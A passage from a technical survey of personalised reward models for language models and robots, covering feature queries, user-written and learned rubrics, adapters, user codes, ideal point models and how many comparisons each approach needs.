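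Feature queries may also have helped indirectly. In a pilot study, people's choices between trajectories matched their estimated rewards much more closely when the comparisons came with feature queries. The estimated reliability of their choices rose from 1.6 to 5.65, which for a reward gap of 0.5 means choosing the better trajectory 94% of the time instead of 69%. Basu and colleagues suggest that the algorithm selected pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to judge. If so, a developer could get part of the benefit by choosing simpler pairs, without asking people for reasons.

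Users do not always know their reasons. In simulations, letting them answer "I don't know" improved the result. For one set of true weights, the probability that the algorithm assigned to weights close to the true ones rose from 0.6 to 0.8. But when the algorithm also used predictions of who would skip to choose its questions, that probability fell to 0.23. The researchers had expected an improvement, and tentatively suggested that their rule for choosing questions worked badly with the more detailed model of the user.

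### Learning from what people leave out

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun et al., 2024) collects more information from each comparison. Users choose between two mushrooms, say which they prefer on each feature, such as colour or smell, and describe in their own words which features mattered. Training gives equal weight to two Bradley–Terry losses, one for the choice between whole mushrooms and one for the choices on single features.

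The method treats any feature a user does not mention as irrelevant to that choice, so it can use the descriptions to create extra training data. It makes new pairs by swapping the values of unmentioned features between the two mushrooms, and keeps the user's original choice as the label. If the user mentions one feature out of six, there are up to 31 ways to swap the other five.

This assumption can erase real preferences. Suppose Ben, whose weights are (−1, 2), chooses B over A and explains that B is more formal. Formality contributed 1.2 to the gap and his dislike of short answers contributed 0.6, so his explanation gives only the main reason. The method would swap the brevity values and add a comparison in which a short, formal response beats a long, casual one. The reward that best fits both comparisons gives brevity a weight of zero. Peng and colleagues swap only the values that appear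 in the pair, which is more cautious than assuming that the feature never matters but does not prevent this error.

When simulated users reported their reasons perfectly, the full method needed fewer comparisons than ordinary training to learn an accurate reward. Its advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task with real people's descriptions, which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features.

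In a further study, 36 people judged mushrooms, with 12 answering each kind of question, and the full method again learned the most accurate rewards. However, they were applying scoring rules that the researchers had given them, so the study shows that people can report which parts of a known rule matter, which is easier than explaining their own tastes.

The evidence on effort is also thin. People who answered the feature questions without writing descriptions took longer and were more frustrated than those who only compared mushrooms. People who answered the questions and wrote descriptions did not differ significantly from the comparison-only group, although they had the most work to do. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that describing reasons feels natural. With 12 people in each group, the result could equally reflect who happened to be in which group.

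### Teaching a robot a new feature

Feature queries and descriptions only work with features the developer has already coded. They can establish that Ben cares about formality, but they cannot add a feature for jokes. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) presents a way for a person to teach a robot arm a feature it lacks.

The person teaches the robot a feature with feature traces. To teach it about closeness to a laptop, for example, they place the robot's hand directly above the laptop and move it away until the distance is comfortable. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights. The feature's value should be highest at the start of each trace and fall steadily towards the end.

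A neural network learns the feature from the order of the positions along each trace. Training minimises −log σ(φ(earlier) − φ(later)) for every pair of positions in a trace, which is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to a feature instead of a reward. A second loss pushes the feature's values at the start of all traces towards one common value and its values at the end towards another. A typical trace in the experiments had 31 positions and gave 465 ordered pairs, so a few traces can be enough. Four traces from an expert produced good features for distance from a laptop and height above a table.

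The robot can also detect that a feature is missing. When a person pushes the arm to correct its path, the robot calculates how the push changed the features it already has, then finds the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount. If the real push was much larger, the person was probably concerned about something those features don't capture, and the robot asks for feature traces. It then adds the new feature with a weight of zero and uses the original push to update that weight.

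Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people with technical backgrounds to teach three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, with ten traces for each feature. The learned features were far closer to the true ones than untrained networks were, and not significantly worse than features taught by experts. Because the researchers told participants which features to teach, the study did not test whether people could identify and teach a concern of their own.

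The benefit depended on how much of the reward rested on these noisy features. When the robot already had the other features and novices taught it only the missing one, the learned reward was more accurate than one that a neural network learned directly from expert demonstrations. When novices taught all the features, there was no reliable advantage. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to the mouse interface, which they had to use because of the pandemic, and point out that the competing method had demonstrations from the physical robot.

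Teaching features one at a time avoids the merging that occurred in the driving study, but it still requires an expert to make choices. Training worked poorly when the network received both the positions and the orientation of the arm, because the two were correlated in the traces, so the researchers decided which kind of input each feature could use. Some concerns are also hard to express as a movement. A person who wants the robot to make them comfortable may not know where a trace for comfort should begin.

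### Writing the features in words

A language model can judge whether a response contains a joke without any training on Ben's feedback, so his features can be written as a rubric. The rubric might require a response to avoid slang, give reasons, run to at least two paragraphs and contain a joke. The simplest score is the share of criteria that a response meets, so meeting three of these four gives a score of 0.75. In the linear formula, each of the m criteria is a feature with a value of 0 or 1 and a weight of 1/m.

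Few people have written such a list, so recent systems generate one from a user's history. *PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi, 2025) does this for stories. A language model reads the user's past choices or reviews and writes a description of their tastes. A model instructed to act as that user then writes three to five criteria, scores a draft story against them and suggests changes. Another copy of the model revises the story, and the cycle repeats up to seven times.

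On one dataset, most of the improvement came from the rubric. An automatic judge preferred stories written with a rubric to those written without one in 69% of comparisons when the system also used the description of the user's tastes, and in 86% when it used the raw history instead. With a rubric, replacing the raw history with the description made almost no difference (51%). But on a second dataset, built from film reviews, the full system scored 7.49 out of 10 both with and without a rubric.

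In the first dataset, the history was a single choice between two plots. One choice can hardly reveal three to five personal criteria, so much of each rubric probably came from the language model's general criteria for good stories. Ueda and Takayanagi partly address this problem by comparing their system with one that revises stories using a fixed, general rubric. Their system won 83% of the time. The judge was also a language model, though one trained to predict individual readers' preferences.

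### Checking a rubric against a user's history

*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains the model that writes the criteria and adds a check on them. The model reads a sample of texts by one user and proposes criteria, each about a single quality. A second, larger model checks every criterion against every text in the sample. In the strictest setting, a criterion is kept only if all the texts satisfy it.

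This check removes criteria that fit only one text, but it keeps those that nearly any text would satisfy. Training therefore rewards the rubric writer for separating the user's writing from imitations. For each user, the researchers set aside one real text and had several personalised language models write their own versions. Let S be the score of a text under the rubric. The reward is proportional to the product, over all the imitations, of

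σ(κ·(S(real text) − S(imitation)))

where κ sets how sharply the reward responds to the gap. Because the terms are multiplied, a rubric that fails to distinguish even one imitation from the real text loses much of its reward. One version of the method also multiplies the product by S(real text), so that the user's own writing has to score well in absolute terms.

Each cell gives the percentage of texts that met every criterion in the user's rubric, first for the user's own texts and then for the most successful imitation.

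| How the rubric writer was trained | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 93.1 / 93.0 | 89.2 / 89.9 | 80.4 / 81.6 |
| To accept the user's texts | 100 / 100 | 95.4 / 98.5 | 99.8 / 99.9 |
| To accept the user's texts and reject imitations | 93.1 / 90.5 | 84.8 / 77.0 | 83.2 / 81.4 |

Without special training, the rubrics did not separate users' texts from those of their best imitators, and the model produced no usable criteria for about half of the Amazon reviewers. Rewarding the model only for accepting the user's texts led to criteria that almost any text could meet. With training against imitations, the model produced a rubric for nearly every user, and the real texts scored 1.8 to 7.8 points higher than the imitations across all three tasks.

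These margins are small because the best imitations came from models trained on users' past writing. The rubrics separated users' writing from generic text much more clearly. On Reddit, 84.8% of users' own posts met all the rubric criteria, compared with 21.9% of posts from a basic language model not trained on the user's history. The trained rubric writer also worked for buyers of CDs and vinyl records who were not in its training data.

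The check on history contributed less than the training. Without the check, the margin on Amazon reviews fell from 2.6 points to 1.1, and the share of users with a usable rubric fell from 99% to 91%. Without the training, the margin was 0.1.

The larger problem is that the method identifies how people write, which may not be what they want to read. The criterion "uses no capital letters" would distinguish a reviewer who never uses them from a language model, but that reviewer might still be annoyed if an assistant wrote that way. Qiu and colleagues did not ask users whether they agreed with their rubrics, so their results cannot show how many criteria have this problem.

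### From a user profile to criteria

A developer could skip the rubric and give the reward model the user's history directly. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question came with about five criteria for what that user wanted from an answer, and a profile of ten of the user's earlier questions and the explanations they had given with them. The language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the criteria and one that avoided them, and a reward model had to pick the first.

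Without the profile, the best reward model was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. It could beat chance because personal criteria overlap with general quality. A user who wants advice on talking to a supervisor, for example, wants what most people would consider sensible advice. Human raters also scored the intended answers higher for helpfulness, at about 4.9 out of 5, compared with between 4.3 and 4.6 for the others.

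Adding the raw profile to the prompt lowered the accuracy of general reward models. Ma and colleagues explain that these models were trained to score answers to a question, not to infer what a user's old questions imply about a new one. They then trained a separate language model, called a planner, to turn the question and the profile into a list of criteria. Given this list instead of the profile, the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than with no information about the user.

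When Gemini 3 Flash received the true criteria, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. This suggests that inferring what a user wants is much harder than applying clear criteria. But the test was biased towards this conclusion, because the same model had written the answers by following or avoiding those criteria. Real users' preferences are unlikely to fit a list of criteria this neatly.

Training reward models to use profiles gave mixed results. Ma and colleagues compared five training methods on three subjects, for 15 cases per model size. Adding the profile raised accuracy in 12 cases for models with 8 billion parameters, but lowered it in 10 cases for models with 3 billion. The best of the smaller models did not use the profile and was right about 70% of the time, so the difficulty is not simply that small models are too weak for the task.

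High accuracy on these pairs does not guarantee better answers in use. Six reward models each chose the best of 16 responses, and a language model judged the chosen responses against the user's criteria. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy ranked second for the quality of its chosen responses. Across the six models, the rank correlation between accuracy and this quality was 0.26, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was lower for two older benchmarks, at 0.09, but six models are too few to establish a difference.

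### Letting users write and revise their criteria

The most direct way to find out whether Ben agrees with a criterion is to let him edit it. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, built a tool for this, meant for people who want feedback on their writing. The user lists criteria, describes between three and six levels of quality for each, and sets weights that add up to 100. A language model assigns a level on each criterion and can explain why it did not choose a higher one. The overall score is

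(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / L

where sₖ is the level reached on criterion k and L is the highest level. With weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25 and levels of 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, the score is 56. Here the user supplies both parts of a personal reward, the features and the weights, and no comparisons are necessary.

People often write vague criteria or overlapping levels. The tool therefore evaluates the rubric against a second rubric for judging rubrics, which Bai and colleagues compiled from research on assessment, and suggests improvements. In experiments with 48 people revising texts and 36 people creating rubrics, the tool improved both the texts and the rubrics more than simpler kinds of feedback did. Participants also felt that its judgements agreed better with their own. Language models did the scoring, and two human experts confirmed that the scores were reasonable.

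A well-written criterion can still misstate what the user wants. The rubric for rubrics can be used to catch vague criteria like "be engaging", but not to check whether Ben wants a joke in every answer, including one about a medical diagnosis. He may not realize that he doesn't until he sees such an answer.

Bai and colleagues cite earlier research in which people added, split and rewrote their criteria as they evaluated more outputs, a pattern known as criteria drift. This is a problem for every kind of personal feature. A developer could refit Ben's weights from a few new answers if only the weights changed, but if he starts to notice something new, the developer needs a new feature, and his old comparisons or texts may not reflect it. The tool lets users revise a rubric at any time, and six people tried this on writing they chose. That test is too small to show how quickly criteria drift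 or whether they eventually settle.

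## Designs that share only part of the features

A shared feature set can't fully represent the preferences of a user who cares about something that none of its features measures. Suppose Ben also wants answers to cite sources. The new feature is 1 for an answer with sources and 0 for one without, and Ben's weight on it is 3. Response A cites sources and response B does not, so A's reward rises from −0.5 to 2.5 while B's stays at 1.3. Ben's probability of preferring A is then σ(1.2) = 0.77. A model with only the brevity and formality features would still predict 0.14, even with the right weights on both.

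Refitting the two weights can match this pair. If Ben's weight on brevity goes from −1 to 4, the gap becomes 4 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the model predicts 0.77. But the new weight implies that Ben loves short answers, when he actually finds them annoying. The refitted model also fails on other pairs. The table keeps the brevity and formality of both responses fixed and changes only which of them cites sources. Because the two-feature model uses only brevity and formality, it gives every version the same probability.

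| Which response cites sources | Ben's true chance of preferring A | Model with his correct two weights | Model refitted to the first row | Model refitted to all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Both, or neither | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Only B | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

The last column assumes that "only A", "only B", "both" and "neither" are equally common. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest at the average of the true probabilities, 0.27, which corresponds to a gap of −1.0 instead of −1.8. So leaving out citing makes Ben's feelings about brevity and formality look weaker than they are, even when citing varies independently of them.

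### What a missing feature costs

A model can lack features because of how it was trained. Barreto and colleagues varied the chance that a simulated user would like each of 13 properties. At 50%, every user is as likely as one with the opposite preferences, so the pooled answers to any pair split evenly. A model trained on those answers without rater labels can't predict them better than chance, so training gives it no incentive to compute any of the properties. This may be why refitting such a model's final layer to each user's ten answers did not help.

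They also tested a case where the new user's preferences were not guaranteed to lie in the span. The "users" were publicly available reward models, eight for one dataset and ten for another. Each model in turn served as the new user, and the rest supplied the training data. Because these models mostly agree, the researchers kept only pairs on which at least three disagreed with the majority. After 50 answers from the new user, features learned with rater labels matched or beat both the unadapted model and the refitted final layer in most cases. The other models' disagreements evidently covered a useful part of the new user's preferences. But a reward model already averages over many people, so its preferences are probably less idiosyncratic than Ben's.

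Optimising an incomplete reward can do much more harm than a wrong prediction on one pair. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person whose utility depends on L attributes of the world, all of which draw on limited resources, and a machine whose reward includes only some of those attributes. Once the easy gains are gone, the machine can raise the attributes in its reward only by taking resources from the others. The paper's theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such reward indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

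Suppose Ana also valued sources, but her reward model had no feature for them. Citations make an answer longer, so an assistant trained on her two-feature reward would strip them out. Her loss would be limited because the number of citations can't fall below zero, whereas the theorem's unlimited loss requires an attribute that can keep getting worse. Choosing the best of 40 responses is also far from indefinite optimisation. For a personalised chatbot, then, the theorem is better read as a warning that stronger optimisation makes an omitted feature more harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can do better by updating the reward during optimisation, but this requires somebody to notice that a feature is missing.

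### Detecting that no weighting fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way for the robot to detect this. When a person demonstrates a task or pushes the robot's arm, the robot estimates the weights together with β, the person's reliability. The estimate of β is high if some weighting makes the behaviour look close to optimal, and low if none does. When it is low, the robot changes its weights only a little instead of adopting the weighting that best fits the behaviour. The feature traces described earlier build on this idea by having the person teach the robot the missing feature.

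The same calculation works for comparisons. If the robot's designers had given it Ben's correct two weights and it estimated only β from the four versions in the table, its estimate would be 1.0/1.8, or about 0.57. The true value is 1, so Ben would look a little over half as reliable as he is.

But a careless user with no hidden concerns produces the same low value. Repeating questions would distinguish the two. A careless Ben would choose A about 27% of the time in every version, while a Ben who wants sources would choose it 77% of the time when only A has them and almost never when only B does. This takes many repeats, and the developer must already have varied the citations, perhaps by accident. Low reliability is a reason to look for a missing feature, but it doesn't identify which one.

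### Where the personal part goes

A developer who suspects that the shared features are too few can add user-specific components to a reward model in several places. The designs below are often grouped as personalised reward models, but they differ greatly in how much they let the reward function vary between users.

| Design | Same for everyone | Particular to one user | Can it represent a concern that no training rater had? |
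|---|---|---|---|
| Personal heads | lower layers of the network | upper layers, or only a final weighted sum | only if upper layers are personal |
| Adapters with a shared factor | the original network and one factor of the adapter | the other factor | within limits |
| User code | the whole network | a short list of numbers fed into it | no |
| Ideal points | a map of responses and a few typical users | the proportions in which to mix those users | no |
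| One personal feature | the other features | one feature and all the weights | yes |

### Shared lower layers with personal heads

The later layers of a neural network combine what the earlier layers detect. A natural design shares the early layers among all users and gives each user their own later layers, together called a head.

Park and colleagues' theory covers a narrower design than this one, for which it is often cited. A pretrained network turns each response into a long list of numbers, a shared function condenses the list into k features, and each user has k weights. To prove their guarantees, Park and colleagues assume that every user's true reward is a weighting of the features that the best shared function computes, which rules out users in Ben's position. For most of the guarantees, they also assume that the training users' weight vectors are spread over all k directions, so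 that every feature matters to enough people for the model to learn it.

In their experiments, Park and colleagues used a looser design. They froze the first 70% of a language model's layers, used the output of those layers as the shared representation, and added a linear layer for each person. Their description is less clear about what happened to the other 30%. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), who used the method as a baseline in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, describe the remaining layers as the personalised heads.

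The two readings are different designs. If everyone's comparisons train the upper layers together, the result is a shared feature set with personal weights, and that set still won't include Ben's citations unless other raters care about them. If each person has their own upper layers, Ben's can learn to detect citations from whatever the lower layers pass on. But then no user's comparisons affect anyone else's model, because the only shared layers are frozen. The features users share come from the language model's earlier training, not from their feedback. Each person's head would also have roughly 2 billion parameters, which is 30% of a model with 8 billion. Park and colleagues had 5,373 comparisons from each of their five annotators, more than any ordinary user will supply.

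Park and colleagues also tried freezing the entire language model and training only the last layer, which did worse than freezing 70% of the model. This result bears on Barreto and colleagues' test, in which the final layer was refitted. A shortage of answers is a less convincing explanation here, since each person had given thousands. The result supports the view that features learned without data on raters' disagreements lack some of what people disagree about, at least in a form that a weighted sum can use. However, the two tests aren't quite comparable, because the frozen network here was a language model trained to write summaries, not a reward model trained on pooled preferences.

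### Adapters with a shared and a personal factor

Liu and colleagues' own method, P-ShareLoRA, makes the personal part smaller and spreads it through the network. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of retraining a large model cheaply. LoRA leaves each large table of numbers in the network as it is and adds the product of two thin tables. In P-ShareLoRA, one of the two is the same for everybody:

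Θᵤ = Θ₀ + B·Wᵤ

Here Θ₀ is the original table, B is the shared factor, and Wᵤ is the factor specific to user u. If Θ₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and Wᵤ is 8 by 4,096, so each holds 32,768 numbers.

The layer now outputs Θ₀x + B(Wᵤx). The personal factor Wᵤ computes eight numbers from the input x, and the shared factor B determines how those numbers change the output. Ben's factor could measure whether a text contains references while Ana's measures something else, and both results would affect the output through the same eight channels. In this sense users have their own features, but the choice of features is limited. For Ben's feature to work, the frozen network must already represent references in some form, and one of the shared channels must affect the reward in the way he needs.

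If Wᵤ has only one column, it is a list of eight numbers. If the reward is also linear in these numbers, the design reduces to shared features with a weight vector for each user. Liu and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues' theory corresponds to this case.

Their own theory doesn't assume that everybody fits. Let Δᵤ be the change to the original network that would reproduce user u's true reward, and let Δ̂ᵤ be that user's part of the best approximation with a single shared factor of rank k. The bound on how far user u's policy falls short contains the term

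bᵤ = ‖Δᵤ − Δ̂ᵤ‖²

which is the squared size of whatever the shared factor leaves out. Collecting more comparisons shrinks other terms in the bound but not this one. It puts a number on Ben's problem, although nobody can compute it in practice without knowing his true reward.

Good average performance can hide a large bᵤ for an individual user. In the version of the bound that averages over users, the personal terms disappear, and what remains depends on the average bᵤ across users. If one user in 100 has a bᵤ of 9 and the others lose almost nothing, the average is about 0.09. A developer who looks only at average performance would conclude that the shared factor is adequate, although it is adequate for only 99 of the 100 users.

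The product of two unknown tables makes training sensitive to its starting point, as it does for features and weights. Liu and colleagues tried three procedures, each lasting three passes over the data:

- training the shared and personal factors together from a standard random start;
- training one adapter on everybody's answers for two passes, then personalising for one;
- doing the same with only 0.3 passes of common training, then 2.7 of personal training.

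The two procedures that began with a common adapter predicted the annotators' choices better than the other methods tested, including one adapter for everyone and a separate adapter for each person. The margin over Park and colleagues' method was about one percentage point. All five annotators were also in the training data, so the comparison did not test new users. For a new user, the developer would freeze B and fit Wᵤ. This is no longer a logistic regression, and Wᵤ contains tens of thousands of numbers, so ten answers would determine very little about it.

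### A user code that changes the reward non-linearly

Another approach shares the whole network but lets it respond to the user more flexibly. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model a second input, a short list of numbers z that represents the user. The reward is r(x, z), and the network can learn to combine x and z in any useful way, whereas in the linear designs the user's numbers only multiply the features.

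Suppose z is a single number. In a linear model with one feature, changing the user's weight can only scale the reward or flip its sign. A network that receives z can return Ana's reward when z is 0 and Ben's, including his liking for sources, when z is 1, even though neither reward is a multiple of the other. It can also make the effect of one feature depend on another, so that for users with a certain z, citations affect the reward only in formal answers.

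A second shared network, the encoder, works out the code from a user's comparisons. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw an annotator and a set of their comparisons.
2. Have the encoder turn the set into a probability distribution q over codes.
3. Draw a code z from q and use it to score the responses.
4. Adjust both networks to raise log σ(r(winner, z) − r(loser, z)) − KL(q ‖ p).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p, a fixed distribution that describes a user about whom nothing is known. It penalises the encoder for being more specific about a person than their answers justify. The width of q indicates how uncertain the model still is, and Poddar and colleagues use this to choose informative questions.

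The learned size of the reward gaps can vary widely between users. If a developer trained a single policy for everybody by giving it the code as an input too, users with large reward gaps would dominate its training. Poddar and colleagues train such a policy and address this problem by rescaling the rewards with a method based on classifying pairs, which keeps every user's rewards within similar bounds.

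Even with the extra flexibility, the model is still limited by its training population. If no annotator ever favoured an answer for its sources, nothing in training would lead the network to learn a code for someone who does. The encoder would map Ben's answers to the code of whichever kind of user from training they most resembled. This is the same failure as being outside the span, except that the set of available rewards is now curved instead of flat.

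There is little evidence so far on whether people's preferences need a curved set. Poddar and colleagues report gains of 10 to 25% over earlier methods on language tasks with conflicting users, but those methods did not adapt to the individual. Barreto and colleagues made a closer comparison. They followed Poddar and colleagues' procedure as closely as they could and measured 61.6% accuracy for their linear model, against the 61.5% that Poddar and colleagues had reported. Both figures are for new comparisons from users already in the training data, so they don't show how accurate either model would be for new users.

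### Ideal points in a common space

The designs so far usually assume that a person who likes a feature wants more of it. If Ana's weight on brevity is positive, a linear reward always favours the shorter of two otherwise equal answers, even when it is a single word. But people often prefer a moderate amount. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed the ideal point model for such cases. In this model, each person has a most preferred point in a space of options and tends to choose whichever of two options is nearer to it. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that political science and psychometrics have long used such models to describe how people's preferences differ.

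Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, apply the idea to reward models. A shared network f maps every response, together with its prompt, to a point. With m for the user's ideal point, the reward is the negative squared distance:

rᵤ(x) = −‖f(x) − mᵤ‖²

If the space has one dimension, brevity, and Ana's ideal is 0.6, then responses with brevity 0.9 and 0.3 are equally good, because each is at a squared distance of 0.09 from her ideal. A response at 0.6 is better than both, and no weight on brevity alone can express this preference for a middle value.

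Multiplying out the square shows how close the model is to the linear ones:

−‖f(x) − mᵤ‖² = 2mᵤ·f(x) − ‖f(x)‖² − ‖mᵤ‖²

The last part is the same for every response, so it cancels in any comparison. The rest is a weighted sum of the shared features, with weights 2mᵤ, plus one further feature, ‖f(x)‖², whose weight is −1 for every user. Ideal points therefore add a squared term to the span but do not give any user a private feature. A developer could get the same effect in an ordinary linear model by adding the square of brevity as a feature.

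Chen and colleagues also constrain the users' ideal points. They learn K prototype points and represent each user as a mixture of them, with K nonnegative weights that sum to one. The network then maps the mixture into the common space, which gives mᵤ. To place a new user, the developer freezes the network and the prototypes and fits only the K weights. Before the new user has answered anything, the average of the existing users can serve as a first guess.

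In a second version, the ideal depends on the prompt, so that somebody can want brief answers to factual questions and long ones to requests for advice. Each prototype is now a function gₖ that turns a prompt c into an ideal direction, and the reward measures how well the response matches the user's mixture of directions:

rᵤ(x, c) = f(x)·Σₖ wᵤₖgₖ(c) = Σₖ wᵤₖ[f(x)·gₖ(c)]

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of K shared features, each of which depends on the prompt and the response. LoRe adopted the same design the following year, including the constraint on the weights, and the two differ only in a normalisation of the vectors' lengths. Both can represent a user who wants sources as a mixture of the prototypes only if at least one prototype rewards sources.

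Chen and colleagues present mixing as a compromise between one reward for everybody and a separate model for each user. Park and colleagues suggest a coarser alternative, in which each user belongs to exactly one of K groups and gets that group's weights. This would suit Ben even less well than mixing, because it would treat him as having all the tastes of the group he most resembled. However, a developer would need to train only K language models, regardless of the number of users.

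### Shared features plus one personal feature

The remaining design is the one that the driving study used. Applied to Ben, it gives the reward

r(x) = w·φ(x) + v·ψ(x)

where φ holds brevity and formality, and ψ is his alone. If ψ measures citations, then w = (−1, 2) and v = 3 reproduce every row of the first table exactly.

The shared weights and the personal feature ψ have to be fitted together. Suppose the developer instead adapted the shared weights first, as for any new user, and then trained ψ on the remaining errors. If only the shorter answers in Ben's comparisons had cited sources, the first step would raise his weight on brevity towards 4. That would leave few errors for ψ to explain, and the model would keep sending him terse answers. Fitting both parts at once does not help if brevity and citations always go together, because Ben's choices are then equally consistent with either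 explanation. To distinguish them, the developer has to show him a long answer with sources beside a short one without.

How much data the personal feature needs depends on its form. A small neural network can overfit one person's answers, as the driving study illustrated. A written criterion such as "cites sources", which a language model checks, adds only one weight to Ben's existing two, so adapting to him is still a logistic regression, now with three known features. The difficult part is then finding the criterion. A feature query with the option "something else" might be enough, if Ben can say what he meant by it.

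A developer who does this for many users will sometimes find that the same criterion recurs. The developer should then add it to the shared set, so that a new user can get a weight on it without explaining it first.

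## How many comparisons each approach needs

A reward model has to learn its user-specific part from that user's own answers, but it can learn its shared part from everyone's. Counting the unknown parameters in each part therefore gives a first estimate of how much feedback a design needs. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) made this count for the ideal point model described earlier, in which users prefer options closer to their own ideal.

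### Counting the unknowns

PAL learns a network that places responses in a space, then uses ordinary distance. Canal and colleagues instead start from options whose d features are already known, and learn how to measure the distance between them. A rule for measuring distance is called a metric. Suppose a response misses a user's ideal by a on brevity and by b on formality. Its squared distance from the ideal is then

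m₁a² + m₂b² + 2m₃ab

The numbers m₁ and m₂ set how much each miss counts, and m₃ sets how the two misses interact. If m₃ is positive, a response that is both too short and too formal is worse than the two faults added together. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, fitted such a metric to one user at a time. Their example is a shoe buyer who prefers one material at $50 and perhaps another at $200.

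With d features, the metric has one number for each feature and one for each pair of features, for a total of D = d(d + 1)/2. Canal and colleagues assume that all users share the metric. Each user's ideal point adds d numbers.

They begin with an idealised user who gives exact measurements. Instead of choosing between options x and y, this user reports how much larger the squared distance to x is than the squared distance to y. If M is the metric, written as a d × d table, and u is the ideal point, the report is

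δ = xᵀMx − yᵀMy − 2uᵀM(x − y)

The unknowns M and u multiply each other here, which makes the equation awkward to solve. Replacing −2Mu with a single unknown vector v removes the problem:

δ = xᵀMx − yᵀMy + v·(x − y)

Each measurement now gives one linear equation. As with PAL, the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with personal weights (here −v), plus terms shared by all users. In this model, the shared terms include products of features as well as squares.

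With K users there are D + dK unknowns, and the users must supply at least as many equations. On average, each user has to give

d + D/K

measurements. For d = 10, D is 55. One user alone needs 65 measurements, two users need 37.5 each, and 55 users need 11 each. Adding users spreads the cost of the metric ever more thinly, but nobody can give fewer than ten, because only a user's own answers reveal their ideal point.

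Canal and colleagues construct a set of questions that meets this minimum exactly, which proves that it is attainable. They also construct a set that has enough measurements but does not determine the unknowns, so the choice of questions matters as well as the number. For a single user, randomly chosen pairs are enough with high probability if there are somewhat more of them than the minimum. Canal and colleagues expect the same for several users but have not proved it.

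The questions must also involve at least D + d + 1 different options, no matter how many users there are. That minimum is 66 for ten features and about 8.4 million if the features are the 4,096 numbers that a language model might produce for each response.

### When each user answers too few questions

Each user's first d measurements are needed to locate that user's ideal point, and only measurements beyond those help to determine the metric. For example, when d is 10, the metric has 55 numbers. If 55 users give 11 measurements each, the one extra measurement from each user is enough to determine all 55. If they give only ten each, no measurements are left for the metric.

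Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) prove in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that if every user gives d or fewer exact measurements, every possible metric fits all the data perfectly, even with infinitely many users.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose Ana's ideal brevity is 0.6 and the metric is a single number, m = 1. Asked about responses with brevity 0.9 and 0.5, she reports a difference of 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. But m = 2 with an ideal of 0.65 gives 2 × (0.0625 − 0.0225), which is also 0.08, and any other positive m fits with some other ideal point. Asking more people one question each would not determine m, because each person adds one equation and one unknown ideal point.

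Asking Ana a second question is enough to tell whether m is 1 or 2. For responses with brevity 0.5 and 0.1, she would report −0.24 if m is 1 and −0.56 if m is 2.

The theorem covers almost every finite set of options, but Wang and colleagues found an exception. If the options that users compare vary in only r dimensions, r(r + 1)/2 users with r + 1 exact measurements each are enough. For responses that differ only in brevity and formality, three users with three measurements each would be enough to determine how those two features contribute to distance, however many other features the responses have. The measurements would not determine how the other features contribute.

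A developer can learn the whole metric by repeating this with many such groups of options and combining the results. When the options in each group vary along a single line, each group contributes one number, so the developer needs at least D groups. In a simulation with ten features, which requires at least 55 lines, Wang and colleagues used 80. With enough users for each line, two noisy choices per user were enough to estimate the metric well.

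The method needs fewer comparisons because it does not estimate each user's ideal point. Two answers about a single line cannot locate that point in ten dimensions, so the developer learns the shared metric but must ask each user more questions before personalising anything. The method also depends on the options falling into such groups. In the simulations, it still worked when options departed slightly from the lines, but its accuracy fell as the departures grew. Wang and colleagues used only synthetic data, so they did not test whether real responses have this structure.

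### From exact measurements to choices

Real users only say which option they prefer, and they are not always consistent. For this case, Canal and colleagues bound the excess loss, which is how much worse the fitted model predicts choices than the best model of the same form. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

√((d² + Kd)/n)

where n is the total number of comparisons from all K users. To keep the excess loss at a given level, n has to grow in proportion to d² + Kd, or d + d²/K for each user. This has the same form as the count for exact measurements, since D is roughly d²/2.

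The bound describes how the need for data grows, so it can't be used to calculate how many questions to ask. A choice carries much less information than an exact measurement, and the bound does not imply that 11 choices are enough wherever 11 exact measurements would be. Because of the square root, halving the excess loss takes four times as many comparisons.

Learning the metric takes fewer comparisons if it depends on only r combinations of the d features. The total then grows as dr + Kr, so with enough users, the number of comparisons per user is proportional to r instead of d. Wang and colleagues' negative result does not rule this out, because it assumes a metric that depends on all d dimensions. Canal and colleagues' proof requires on the order of d² users, though they believe order d would be enough. In their simulation with ten features, ten users and r = 1, a model that used this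 structure predicted new choices best, while fitting a separate metric for each user did poorly.

### More raters or more answers from each rater

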